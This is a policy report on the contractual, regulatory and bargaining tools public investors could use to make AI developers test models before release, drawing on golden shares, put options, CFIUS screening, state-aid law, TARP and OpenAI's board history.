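The usual equity version is a put option, the right to sell the shares back to the company or its founders at an agreed price. Development investors call a put triggered by a breach of their policies a policy put, and Proparco has used one. The triggers in Law Insider's *Proparco Buyback Events Sample Clauses* are business with people on sanctions lists, breaches of embargoes, money of illicit origin, and corrupt, fraudulent or anti-competitive practices. The same contract sets deadlines in an environmental and social action plan, such as a new survey procedure within three months of signing, but missing a deadline is not a listed trigger. Proparco reserved the put for conduct that would make it embarrassing or illegal to remain a shareholder. A public AI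 investor would have to decide whether a skipped safety test is that serious.

The put looks like a strong threat, especially where there are few other buyers, but the law may stop a company from honouring it. FMO's *Evaluation Responsible Exits* (2026), on the Dutch development finance institution, describes how hard it can be to find anyone who will pay a fair price for a minority stake. Britain and Delaware both restrict a company's power to buy back its own shares, to protect its creditors. In 2010 a Delaware court refused to make the software firm ThoughtWorks redeem its investors' preferred shares in full, because the firm lacked the legally available funds. An AI start-up that has spent its cash on computing power could be in the same position. A put against the founders personally avoids these restrictions but works only if they have the money.

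Even if a put succeeds, the public fund leaves the company and loses its reports and veto. The put is useful mainly for getting the company to negotiate again before the fund exercises it. FMO's evaluators make a similar point about shareholders' agreements in general.

### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto decisions listed in the company's charter, whatever the size of its stake. Britain, Brazil and China have used golden shares to keep influence over privatised industries (Fortune, 2025). The United States adopted the idea in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel needed President Trump's approval to take over US Steel. Nippon had already promised to invest $11bn in the American plants, and it added a golden share because of the threat that the takeover would be permanently blocked.

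The share gives its holder the right to appoint one independent director. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* and Spotlight PA (2025) list the decisions that need the holder's consent:

- cutting the investment promised in the national security agreement with the government
- changing US Steel's name or headquarters
- moving its legal home out of the United States
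- moving production or jobs abroad
- buying significant competitors in the United States
- certain decisions to close or idle existing American plants, and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The charter names Trump personally. When he leaves office, the veto passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to CNBC's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). A White House official told CNBC, however, that later presidents could take it over. In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump delegated the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the director.

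The government had already used its power in September 2025, when it intervened to stop US Steel from ending steel processing at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, Fortune reported. The company dropped the plan. The episode suggests that a golden share can work quickly and without a lawsuit. But a plant closure is hard to hide, whereas an AI company could start using an untested model internally without the veto holder knowing.

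A golden share for AI safety could be much narrower than the one in US Steel, letting its holder veto only the release or internal deployment of a model before an agreed test. The share's terms would be in the company's charter, which binds its board, so a court should be more willing to stop a breach than under an ordinary contract. The company might try to avoid the veto by developing the model in an affiliate or merging into a new company with a different charter, so the share would have to cover those moves too. Its value for safety would also depend heavily on who held it, since a politician could trade the veto for jobs or a factory.

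### What ends at a stock market listing

Private investors give up most of these rights when a company goes public. Their preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares if the listing is large enough, which ends any veto attached to them. Their information rights and the voting agreement that gives them board seats also end at the listing. New shareholders do not want to buy into a company whose decisions a few early investors can block. American rules also restrict a listed company from giving important information to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential, and investors who have such information before it is public generally cannot trade the company's shares.

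Azure Power's *Amended and Restated Shareholders Agreement* (2017) is a limited example of this at a subsidiary. Five months after the group listed, ten of the agreement's 25 numbered clauses read "Not Used". The agreement does not give a reason, though a share conversion on the same day may account for some of them. The agreement kept a ban on selling shares to sanctioned or corrupt buyers.

Anthropic's unusual safeguards survived its November 2026 listing because they are in the charter. None of the company's five share classes belongs to the investors of a particular funding round, so if the Series G shares that GIC bought in February carried a veto, no class remains to carry it. Before the listing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated it as unknown whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. The trust kept it, and the new shareholders knew this when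 they bought in.

Separate commercial contracts also survive, because they do not depend on owning shares. Google, AMD and Broadcom still have theirs with Anthropic. A public investor could likewise attach the safety condition to a loan or to computing time. Golden shares can last too. The British government holds them in two listed defence manufacturers, BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce.

None of this means that the law forbids ordinary shareholders from holding safety rights in a listed company. The founder of Moelis kept his vetoes for years after the company listed. Net1 was already trading on Nasdaq and in Johannesburg when it accepted the IFC's policy requirements (IFC 2016), and the IFC was still a shareholder ten years later. Investors lose their rights at a listing mainly because they agreed to in advance, so a public fund should use the original contract to settle whether its rights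 survive a listing, while it can still refuse to invest.

### One skipped test, right by right

The company from the earlier example sells new shares at £10 each. A public fund agrees to invest £10m in two tranches of £5m. The company agrees that, before it releases any new model, an outside laboratory will test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The fund pays the first £5m and receives 500,000 shares. Four months later, with a rival about to launch, the company releases a model without the test.

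| Right | What the fund can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Condition before the first payment | Nothing, as the company met it | The fund owns its shares and has no claim |
| Warranty at signing | Nothing, if the statement was true that day | Helps only if the company must repeat it before the second payment |
| Covenant to test | Sue | Small damages, or perhaps an order to test late |
| Information right | Demand the test report | The fund learns that there isn't one |
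| Board seat | Object, if the release reaches the board | Other directors can outvote its director |
| Veto over release | Seek an injunction | Works if the fund hears before the launch |
| Second tranche | Withhold £5m | The company must find the money elsewhere |
| Clawback | Demand the first £5m | The fund gives up its shares and may wait for cash |
| Put option | Sell 500,000 shares back | £5m at the original price, if the company can lawfully pay |
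| Golden share | Refuse consent, then seek an injunction | Strong before the launch, weak after it |

The company's next step depends a good deal on its share price. Suppose the untested model succeeds and the shares double to £20. The second tranche would have bought the fund 500,000 shares at £10, which are now worth £10m. If the fund withholds its £5m, the company can raise the same sum elsewhere by selling only 250,000 shares. The founders would be better off for having broken the promise, and the fund would have lost a £5m gain by enforcing it.

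A put at the original price fails in the same way, because the fund would be selling £10m of shares for £5m. If the shares had halved in value, both rights would hurt the company. It would lose the tranche when new money was expensive, or have to pay £5m for shares worth £2.5m. Tranches and fixed-price puts are therefore weakest against companies that are doing well, which may also have the most capable models.

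Better drafting can fix part of this. The contract could suspend the company's right to the second £5m until the laboratory has finished the test, while letting the fund buy its remaining 500,000 shares at £10 each at any time. The company would then have to wait for its money but could still be made to sell at the old price. A put at the higher of the original price and the current value would cost the company £10m in the good case, a large sum for a company that raised £45m. However, the founders would anticipate that clause and might ask for a smaller public investment instead.

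## Does the law allow public investors to ask for these rights?

No general rule stops a public fund from asking for the rights described above, but four bodies of law can make a right slow to obtain or hard to justify. Investment screening affects the Singaporean and Gulf funds most, because they buy into American companies from abroad. Subsidy law matters mainly to European governments that invest at home. A fund's mandate limits what the fund may ask for, and directors' duties limit what a company's board may promise.

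### Investment screening in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments that may threaten national security. Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) explains that CFIUS can block a deal or attach conditions to it. For most of its history, CFIUS could review only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. Congress widened its powers in 2018, and the Treasury implemented the change in the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which covers some stakes well short of control.

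The reason for the change was that an investor with a small stake can still learn how a sensitive technology works or influence what the company does with it. The concern is greater when the investor is a state. The UAE's national security adviser chairs MGX, which owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic at first ruled out taking money from the Gulf, partly for national security reasons.

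Under the current text in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a foreign investor's minority stake in a sensitive business comes within the committee's reach, whatever its size, if it brings any of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public
- a board seat, an observer's seat or the right to nominate a director
- any involvement, other than by voting shares, in substantive decisions about the use, development, acquisition or release of critical technologies, or about sensitive personal data or critical infrastructure.

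Most of the rights that investors could use to impose a safety condition are on this list. It includes an observer's seat, even though an observer cannot vote. A veto over the release of AI models fits the last item almost exactly if the model is a critical technology.

It is unclear whether a frontier model is a critical technology. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines the term mostly by reference to export controls, including those on emerging technologies under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department relied on section 1758 when it ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law novel. The department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, on 30 June (Miller,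 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Mythos and Fable were arguably critical technologies during those 18 days.

A frontier developer may count as a sensitive business anyway, because FindLaw's definition also includes companies that hold sensitive personal data about US citizens, and many people tell chatbots about their health. A foreign fund's lawyers would probably advise it to assume the rules apply.

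A safety audit can easily produce the kind of information that the rules protect. FindLaw defines this as information, including methods, that is not in the public domain and is necessary to design, develop, test or manufacture a critical technology. A full report on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might describe how the company trained the model and how testers got around its safeguards.

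The regulations also give an example of how to avoid the problem. A foreign fund buys 5% of a company that is developing a critical technology, and the company promises to tell the fund when it finishes a prototype. The notice gives no technical details, so the fund does not gain access to protected information. A safety condition could work the same way. The outside laboratory would send its full report to the company's board, and the fund would receive only a notice that the model had passed or failed. The fund would find out if a test was skipped, but it could not judge whether a completed test was any good.

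A strong enough veto could count as control, which CFIUS has always been able to review. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, including through special shares or contracts, so a golden share could qualify. In one example, an investor with 9% of the shares and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives has control. In another, an investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not, because its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. The listed protections include vetoes over bankruptcy and the sale of all the company's assets, but none concerns safety, so the committee would judge a safety veto case by case. A veto that applies only until a named test is complete seems less like control than a say over who runs the company does.

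Foreign funds also take some risk by working together. The control regulation gives the example of five unrelated foreign investors that together own half of a company. They control it if they informally agree to vote as a block, but not if they have no such agreement. The committee also considers whether investors belong to the same state, as GIC and Temasek do. The risk is small for funds that own about 1% each, but they should limit any joint agreement to the safety clause.

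The committee can review a deal even when the investor doesn't have to file anything. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a declaration at least 30 days before closing in two cases. One is when a foreign state holds at least 49% of an investor that buys at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business, under the thresholds in eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*. This case is unlikely to apply to investments in frontier developers, since all the investors in the round that GIC led in February together bought less than 8% of Anthropic.

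The other case in which filing is mandatory involves critical technologies that the company would need a licence to export to the investor's country. It applies whatever the size of the stake, and also when an existing investor's rights change. A fund that already owns shares and later negotiates an observer's seat might therefore have to declare the new right, even if it buys no more shares. Where filing is voluntary, CFIUS can still open a review on its own initiative, including after the deal closes, and the president can order the investor to sell.

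American policy makes investing easier for foreign investors who don't ask for these rights. The Trump administration's *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) welcomes investment from all foreign persons if it is passive, meaning it carries no voting, board or other governance rights, no managerial influence and no access to non-public technical information. Sovereign funds that invest in data centres through other funds may choose to be passive enough to limit the jurisdiction of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026).

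Tax law is another reason to stay passive. Foreign governments pay no US tax on certain income from passive American investments (Bramwell 2026, *Treasury, IRS Provide Section 892 Tax Relief for Sovereign Investors*). A government can lose part of this exemption if it has effective control of a business. A single safety veto probably would not amount to effective control, but a fund with billions at stake may not want to take the risk.

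A planned fast track may make it easier for investors to ask for more rights. Trump's memorandum ordered one for investors from allied countries, and in February 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a proposed Known Investor Program. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* describes the proposed criteria as a history of dealing with the committee, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries. The government expects to introduce the programme in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). It would speed up reviews for investors such as GIC, but board seats and audit reports would still be among the rights that lead to a review.

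Some public investors have more freedom. CFIUS exempts qualifying investors from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from its rules on non-controlling stakes, so a qualifying British fund could take an observer's seat at an American developer without coming under them. An American public fund would not be a foreign investor, so it could ask for any of these rights without involving CFIUS. Omarova describes Trump's February 2025 order to plan a US sovereign wealth fund.

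Foreign funds can also invest through an American venture fund. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign investor may sit on the fund's advisory board without coming under review, as long as an American manager runs the fund and the investor gets no protected information and no control over the manager's decisions. A side letter that lets the investor keep its own money out of a careless AI company should meet these conditions, but a right to tell the manager how to vote on that company's safety policy would not.

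### Screening in Britain and the EU

The British and European rules depend more on the size of the stake. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires approval before an investor goes above 25% of the shares or votes in a company in certain sensitive areas, including some kinds of AI. Below that level, ministers can still call in a deal that lets the investor materially influence the company's policy. A veto over releases might give an investor that influence, but a right to a test report probably would not. The act applies to British investors as well as foreign ones. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects deals with foreign state investors to attract scrutiny whatever the size of the stake.

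EU member states screen foreign investments under their own laws, and an EU regulation coordinates the screening. France, for example, counts AI as a critical technology, and an investor from outside the EU needs permission to take control of an unlisted French AI company or to exceed 25% of its votes. A Gulf fund that held 5% of Mistral could therefore ask for the right to an audit report, and that right alone would not require French approval.

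### Subsidy law and the private investor test

The EU generally prohibits state aid, meaning public support that gives selected companies an advantage and could distort competition and trade between member states. Without this rule, governments could try to outspend each other in supporting their own companies. A government's purchase of shares can be state aid if it pays too much. A company that receives illegal aid must normally repay it with interest, so the law matters to founders too.

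A share purchase is not state aid if a private investor of similar size would have made the same deal. The European Commission's 2016 notice on the notion of state aid explains how to apply this test. The test excludes the government's policy aims, so a government cannot, for example, justify a high price by arguing that the investment creates jobs.

Investing alongside private investors makes the test easier to pass. The notice allows the Commission to infer that a deal is on market terms if public and private investors buy at the same time, on the same terms and from comparable positions, and the private share is significant. In a case about a fibre-optic network in Amsterdam, the Commission accepted that a one-third share held by two private investors was significant. Private investors supply £40m of the £50m in the earlier example of a funding round, so their share would easily count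 as significant.

If only the public fund has a safety right, its terms differ from those of the private investors. The government may then be unable to use matching terms as evidence that the price was fair, and may have to show this another way, such as with an independent valuation. That should not be difficult, because the fund has bought the same shares at the same price and the company has taken on an extra obligation. The deal is less generous to the company than a private one, so it is hard to call an advantage. If all the investors sign the same safety covenant, the government avoids this problem.

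The legal problem arises when the fund pays extra for the safety term. Suppose the founders in the example agree to outside testing only if the public fund pays £11 a share while everyone else pays £10. The fund's £10m then buys about 909,000 shares, which are worth £9.09m at the price the other investors pay. The difference of roughly £910,000 is probably a subsidy, because the test does not count policy aims such as safer AI. The government could argue that a private investor would also have paid more for the testing, because an accident could destroy the value of the shares. That argument would be more convincing if a private investor in the same round had paid more for it.

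British law leads to a similar result. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, financial assistance gives a company an advantage only if the terms are better than those it could reasonably expect on the market. The Sovereign AI fund's promise of "market terms" to founders therefore also helps keep its deals outside the subsidy rules. The extra £910,000 would exceed the act's exemption for small sums, £315,000 over three financial years.

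A public body can still give a larger subsidy if it follows the act's principles. Among other things, the subsidy must address a market failure or an unfairness, be proportionate and change what the recipient does. Paying an AI company to accept independent testing could meet these requirements, because the company bears the cost of the tests while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. The fund would have to record the payment as a subsidy and explain it, and a competitor could challenge it before the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

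A public fund should also be careful about how it justifies an investment. In a 2012 ruling on the French state's support for the electricity company EDF, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government relying on the private investor test must show, with evidence from the time of the decision, that it acted as a shareholder and not as a public authority. A fund would weaken the government's case if its papers justified the investment mainly by the safety rights it would bring. The fund should have a financial case that works without the safety term and treat the term as an addition.

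### What fund mandates permit

A sovereign wealth fund has to follow its mandate, the law or instructions that set out what it may invest in and why. The main international standard for these funds is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary principles that a group of governments agreed on in 2008. At the time, many Western politicians feared that foreign states would use their funds for political ends. Singapore, the UAE and Qatar all helped draft the principles.

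Principle 19 calls on funds to invest on economic and financial grounds and to aim for the highest return for the risk. A fund with other aims should set them out clearly in its investment policy and disclose them publicly. The principles therefore allow a fund to pursue AI safety, as long as it says so in advance. Under Principle 21, a fund that exercises its shareholder rights should do so in a way that protects the financial value of its investments.

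Most funds could present a safety condition as a financial precaution, because an accident or a lawsuit could reduce the value of their shares. This argument is convincing for a test that costs little, but less so for a veto that could delay a profitable model by months. The share discount that Bortolotti and his co-authors found for sovereign funds with board seats would make such a veto even harder to justify on financial grounds. A fund that wants one should disclose a safety aim.

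The laws that govern individual funds vary a good deal:

- Norway's finance ministry instructs the country's oil fund to seek the highest possible return at acceptable risk. The fund may not own more than 10% of a listed company's votes, and it may buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said that it intends to list. This largely rules out the early funding rounds in which investors negotiate their rights.
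- Ireland's Strategic Investment Fund would need a commercial reason for a safety condition, given its double mandate. The Irish parliament can add other aims, however, and in 2018 it required the fund to sell its holdings in fossil fuel companies.
- New Zealand's superannuation fund must seek the best return without undue risk, and it must also avoid harming the country's reputation as a responsible member of the world community. This wording gives it a legal basis for refusing to invest in a reckless AI company, or for asking it to improve.

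GIC has no statute of its own. It is a company that invests under a mandate from the Singaporean government, so ministers could probably add a safety aim without passing a law.

### What a company's directors may promise

In Britain, directors can generally agree now to hold back a product that might be very profitable next year, even though they must act in the interests of their company. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to use independent judgement, but it also states that they do not breach this duty by following an agreement that the company has properly made, even if the agreement restricts their later choices. The agreement is acceptable if they honestly believed, when they signed, that it would benefit the company, and getting £10m on good terms is an ordinary reason to sign.

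Under the act, directors must also promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders while considering other things, including its reputation and its effect on the community. This gives them room to accept a safety condition but does not require them to.

Delaware law is similar for ordinary contracts, and since 2024 its corporation law has expressly allowed companies to give investors vetoes. Courts there are more suspicious of promises that would force directors to act against shareholders' interests, especially when the company is for sale. In 1994 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to uphold terms that Paramount's directors had agreed with one bidder, because the terms kept them from getting a better price from another. A board can safely promise not to release an untested model, but a promise always to follow the fund's advice on safety would be much more open to challenge.

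A Delaware company that puts its mission ahead of its shareholders also takes a legal risk. In 2010 a Delaware court cancelled a takeover defence at Craigslist, a classified advertising website. The company's two controlling shareholders, who were also directors, had adopted it partly to protect the site's community culture. The court held that directors of an ordinary company cannot adopt such a defence unless it aims to increase the company's value for its shareholders. A safety condition is easier to justify, since directors can point to the risk of lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Judges rarely question such reasoning if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

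This argument is unnecessary for public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, because their directors can accept a costly safety condition to serve the company's stated purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation described that purpose as developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company later changed this to the long-term benefit of humanity. Both versions are too broad to require any particular test. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status could lead some investors to value the shares less.

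Delaware law also gives a public fund a convenient place to put an audit requirement. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, and its charter or bylaws can require more frequent reports, publication and periodic third-party certification. A fund could ask for a yearly safety audit as part of that certification, and the requirement would survive a stock market listing unless the company amended its charter or bylaws. A company can also give up its public benefit status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024, so a fund that relies on that status should ask for a veto over any change.

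### Which investors can ask for which rights

The table assumes that the American developer counts as a sensitive business with a critical technology, that the investor's stake is below 10%, and that a government investing at home pays the same price as the private investors. "Review" means that the right allows investment screening authorities to review the deal, though the investor does not always have to file.

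| Investor and company | Pass-or-fail test result | Full technical audit report | Board or observer seat | Veto over model releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singaporean or Gulf fund, US developer | Free | Triggers review | Triggers review | Triggers review, possibly as control |
| The same fund, through a US-managed venture fund | Free | Triggers review | Triggers review | Triggers review |
| Qualifying British or Canadian public fund, US developer | Free | Free | Free | Triggers review if it amounts to control |
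| US public fund, US developer | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| British public fund, British AI company | Free | Free | Free | Free, though ministers could call in the deal |
| EU state investment bank, AI company in its own country | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Norway's oil fund, unlisted company with no plan to list | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

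## When would an AI company accept such conditions?

A company will accept a public investor's conditions if P − C > N, where P is the value to the company of the public offer before any conditions, C is the cost of the conditions to the company, and N is the value of its next-best offer. The conditions must therefore cost the company less than P − N, which is how much better the public offer is than the next-best one. Even a very rich fund can have almost no bargaining power, because another investor's money is just as useful to the company.

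The company will usually hold out for less than that maximum. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a standard bargaining model to work out what an AI developer charges its business customers. Each side's gain is measured against what it would get if only their deal fell through, and sides with equal bargaining power split the total gain equally. Tsoy also finds that a legal safety minimum raises spending on safety, but that a strict one cuts profits and may drive the developer out of the market. His model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. A condition of investment is easier to escape than a law, since the company only has to find another investor.

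### A startup offered £10m and computing time

Suppose a startup wants to raise £10m. A public fund offers the money for 20% of the company, which values the company at £50m after the investment. The fund also offers 1 million hours of processor time on a public supercomputer, the most that Britain's Sovereign AI fund gives a startup. If the startup would otherwise have bought those hours at £2 each, they are worth £2m. The £2 price is only an illustration, because rental prices for AI chips vary with the chip and the length of the contract.

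In return, the fund wants an outside laboratory to test every new model before release. The company plans two releases a year for four years. Each test costs it £200,000 plus £100,000 in delayed sales, so the condition costs £2.4m in total.

| Next-best offer | How much better the public offer is | Does the startup accept? |
|---|---|---|
| A private investor pays £10m for 20% | £2m (the computing time) | No |
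| A private investor pays £10m for 25% | £4.5m (the computing time, plus 5% of a £50m company) | Yes, if it cannot bargain the cost down |
| None | Possibly the whole value of the company | Yes |

In the middle case, if each pound the condition costs the company is worth a pound to the fund, two equally strong bargainers would settle on a condition costing £2.25m. The fund would get most of its testing programme.

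A fund with little bargaining power can do better by reducing what the condition costs the company. If the fund pays for the tests, the company bears only the £800,000 cost of the delays, and the startup in the first row accepts too. The payment might count as a subsidy, which the fund would then have to justify.

The computing time may also be worth less to the company than its market price. Saari (2026) points out in *Political Economy of the Private AI* that most European public computing schemes provide capacity for training models, whereas most future demand will come from running them for users. A startup that has finished training still has to rent private computers to serve its customers. If it can use only 400,000 of the free hours, the computing time is worth £800,000 to it.

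Some conditions could benefit the company. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that uncertainty about AI risks puts off business customers. They value an AI investment by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its expected return. The penalty is the standard deviation of the return multiplied by the investor's risk aversion. For an investor with a risk aversion of 0.3, a startup with an expected value of £50m and a standard deviation of £30m has a risk-adjusted value of £50m − 0.3 × £30m = £41m. If a required testing programme cut the expected value by £2.4m but reduced the standard deviation to £20m, the risk-adjusted value would rise to £47.6m − 0.3 × £20m = £41.6m.

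A company in that position should accept the condition even from an investor with nothing special to offer. But it already had a reason to test its models, so by Mazzucato and Rodrik's standard the condition would change little. The calculation includes only the company's own returns, whereas a public investor most needs to pay for conditions that mainly protect other people.

### A frontier developer raising $122bn

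OpenAI closed a funding round in March 2026 with $122bn of committed capital, at a valuation of $852bn, according to Iqbal. If a sovereign wealth fund had offered $5bn of that on condition that an outside laboratory test each major model before release, its offer would have covered 4% of the round and bought 0.6% of the company.

If OpenAI had refused, it would have had to raise the $5bn elsewhere. Other investors might have wanted a 1% discount, which would have cost OpenAI about $50m in extra shares, so it would have rejected any condition that cost more than that. It would have accepted a $10m test, but not one that delayed a major model by a month, because the lost sales could easily have exceeded $50m.

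The fund would have had more influence if its departure had worried the other investors, since a 1% lower price across the whole round would have cost OpenAI about $1.2bn. Lead investors are more likely to have this kind of influence than funds that join later. If all the investors insisted on the same condition, the company would have no better offer. But when a round is popular, any investor that drops the condition can hope for a larger share of it.

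In a July 2025 message to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company's decision to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available. Without that money, he wrote, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic planned to negotiate narrow, purely financial deals that gave investors no leverage over its technology.

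Amodei's message suggests that Gulf investors as a group had a good deal of bargaining power in 2025. Each fund had much less, because Anthropic could turn to the others. He also wanted to keep control away from them partly for safety reasons, since he had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. A Gulf fund that asked for a veto over model releases would have seemed to be seeking the kind of control Anthropic wanted to keep from it, even if the fund's motive was safety. A condition based on a pass-or-fail test would have been much easier to agree to.

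### Banks and airlines that left when they could

The best evidence on how companies respond to unwelcome conditions comes from the 2008 financial crisis. The US government bought preferred shares in hundreds of banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), and banks that took the money had to limit executive pay. In February 2009, Congress passed a law that tightened the limits but also let banks repay the money sooner. The original terms had generally barred repayment for three years, according to the official audit *Exiting TARP Repayments by the Largest Financial Institutions*.

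Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Luann Lynch studied 263 listed banks that the government had approved for TARP (reported in Hayward, 2012). Thirty-five turned the money down, and banks with higher chief executive pay were more likely to do so. Those 35 lent as much afterwards as the banks that accepted, and their finances were just as strong. *Assessing TARP* (Bayazitova and Shivdasani, 2012) also found that strong banks stayed out, and that concerns about pay led banks to reject the money or leave the programme.

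Other banks took the money and repaid it as soon as they could. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) examines which listed banks left the program in 2009. Banks were significantly more likely to leave if they raised private capital that year, were larger, or had fewer bad loans. The published paper also links early exit to high chief executive pay in 2008, but that result is less secure. According to an earlier abstract on Wilson's website, *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the banks.

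Banks were not randomly assigned to pay limits in any of these studies. Strong banks tend to pay their executives more and can raise private money more easily, so it is hard to tell how many left because they disliked the limits and how many left because they could raise money elsewhere. Either reason fits the bargaining rule, since pay limits make the conditions less attractive and private capital improves the next-best offer.

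The government also made it easier for banks to leave TARP. Regulators relaxed the repayment requirements for Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC, which wanted to leave partly to avoid the pay limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*. The Treasury also agreed to cancel half of its warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) in any bank that raised enough private equity by the end of 2009.

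Most banks still accepted the conditions, including 228 of the 263 in the study by Cadman, Carter and Lynch. They were more wary of losing control of their boards. The Treasury could appoint directors at a bank that missed six dividend payments to it. *The Carrot and the Stick* (2024) found that the number of banks missing payments dropped sharply after the fifth, which suggests that many found the money for the sixth to keep the government off their boards. Where the Treasury appointed directors, the bank's performance improved and its chief executive's pay fell.

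A public AI investor could copy this design by taking a right to appoint a director that begins only after the company has skipped, say, two agreed tests. Founders who intend to run the tests would have little reason to object, because they would not expect the investor to use the right. The clause could still deter them from skipping tests later.

Canada attached conditions to its emergency loans for large employers during the pandemic. Borrowers had to publish yearly reports on their climate risks, keep up their operations in Canada, limit executive pay and stop paying dividends, according to *Canada Enterprise Emergency Funding Corporation continues protecting Canadian jobs* (2022), a notice from CEEFC, the state-owned company that ran the scheme.

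Few companies took these loans. *LEEFF program details far too fuzzy*, an opinion piece by Stedman and Aliakbari of the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed the climate terms before the government had approved any applications. Companies had other reasons to stay away. CEEFC lent each company at least C$60m and wanted warrants, and its ban on dividends probably put off more shareholders than the yearly climate report did. No one has separated the effect of the climate terms from that of the other terms.

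Air Canada is a clearer case. It agreed to a C$3.975bn package in April 2021, withdrew from it that November, and bought back about 7.3 million warrants two months later, according to Canaccord Genuity (2022), which advised CEEFC. The government received C$82m for the warrants (Canada Development Investment Corporation, *Annual Report 2022*, 2023). Transat, a smaller airline that was still in trouble, took another loan in July 2022 and was the only company to apply in the scheme's last year. CEEFC agreed to cancel half of Transat's new warrants if the airline repaid early, as in the TARP warrants.

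Strict conditions can therefore leave a public investor with only the companies that can't raise money elsewhere. This was arguably a good result for TARP, because banks that did not need the money did not take it, but it would be a poor one for AI safety, because the developers with the most capable models usually have the most funding offers. Ordinary shares at least make it harder for a company to escape the conditions later. A bank could repay the Treasury and be free of the pay limits, but an AI company can't return a shareholder's money unless the shareholder agrees or the contract allows it.

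### A $30m grant with a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30m over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, especially from a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the research that the money paid for.

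OpenAI had good reason to accept the conditions on Open Philanthropy's grant. It could not sell shares, and the grant made up roughly a fifth of all its donations. OpenAI later said that it had raised less than $45m from Elon Musk and more than $90m from its other donors. To provide the same share of a round the size of OpenAI's in 2026, a funder would need about $27bn.

OpenAI soon had better funding options. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors, and Microsoft put in $1bn, more than 30 times the size of the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a researcher who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year.

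In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and two of the other three directors then left the board. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The 2023 dispute at OpenAI is discouraging for an investor that hopes to rely on a board seat. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not keep him out because the staff and Microsoft could carry on without the board. A public fund with one seat among seven would have less formal power than Toner and her colleagues had. However, the dispute was not only about safety, and Karnofsky may have influenced OpenAI in ways that outsiders can't see.

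### When investors set terms for the state

Leevi Saari, who studies the financing of European AI, argues that private investors have begun to set conditions for governments instead of the other way round. He calls this the "inversion of conditionality". The EU wants investors to back AI companies that stay in Europe, but few European investors will wait many years for a return, so those who are willing can ask for something in exchange. Saari's examples include Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire who has invested in AI startups and provided them with computing power, and Dieter Schwarz, the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, who backed the German developer Aleph Alpha.

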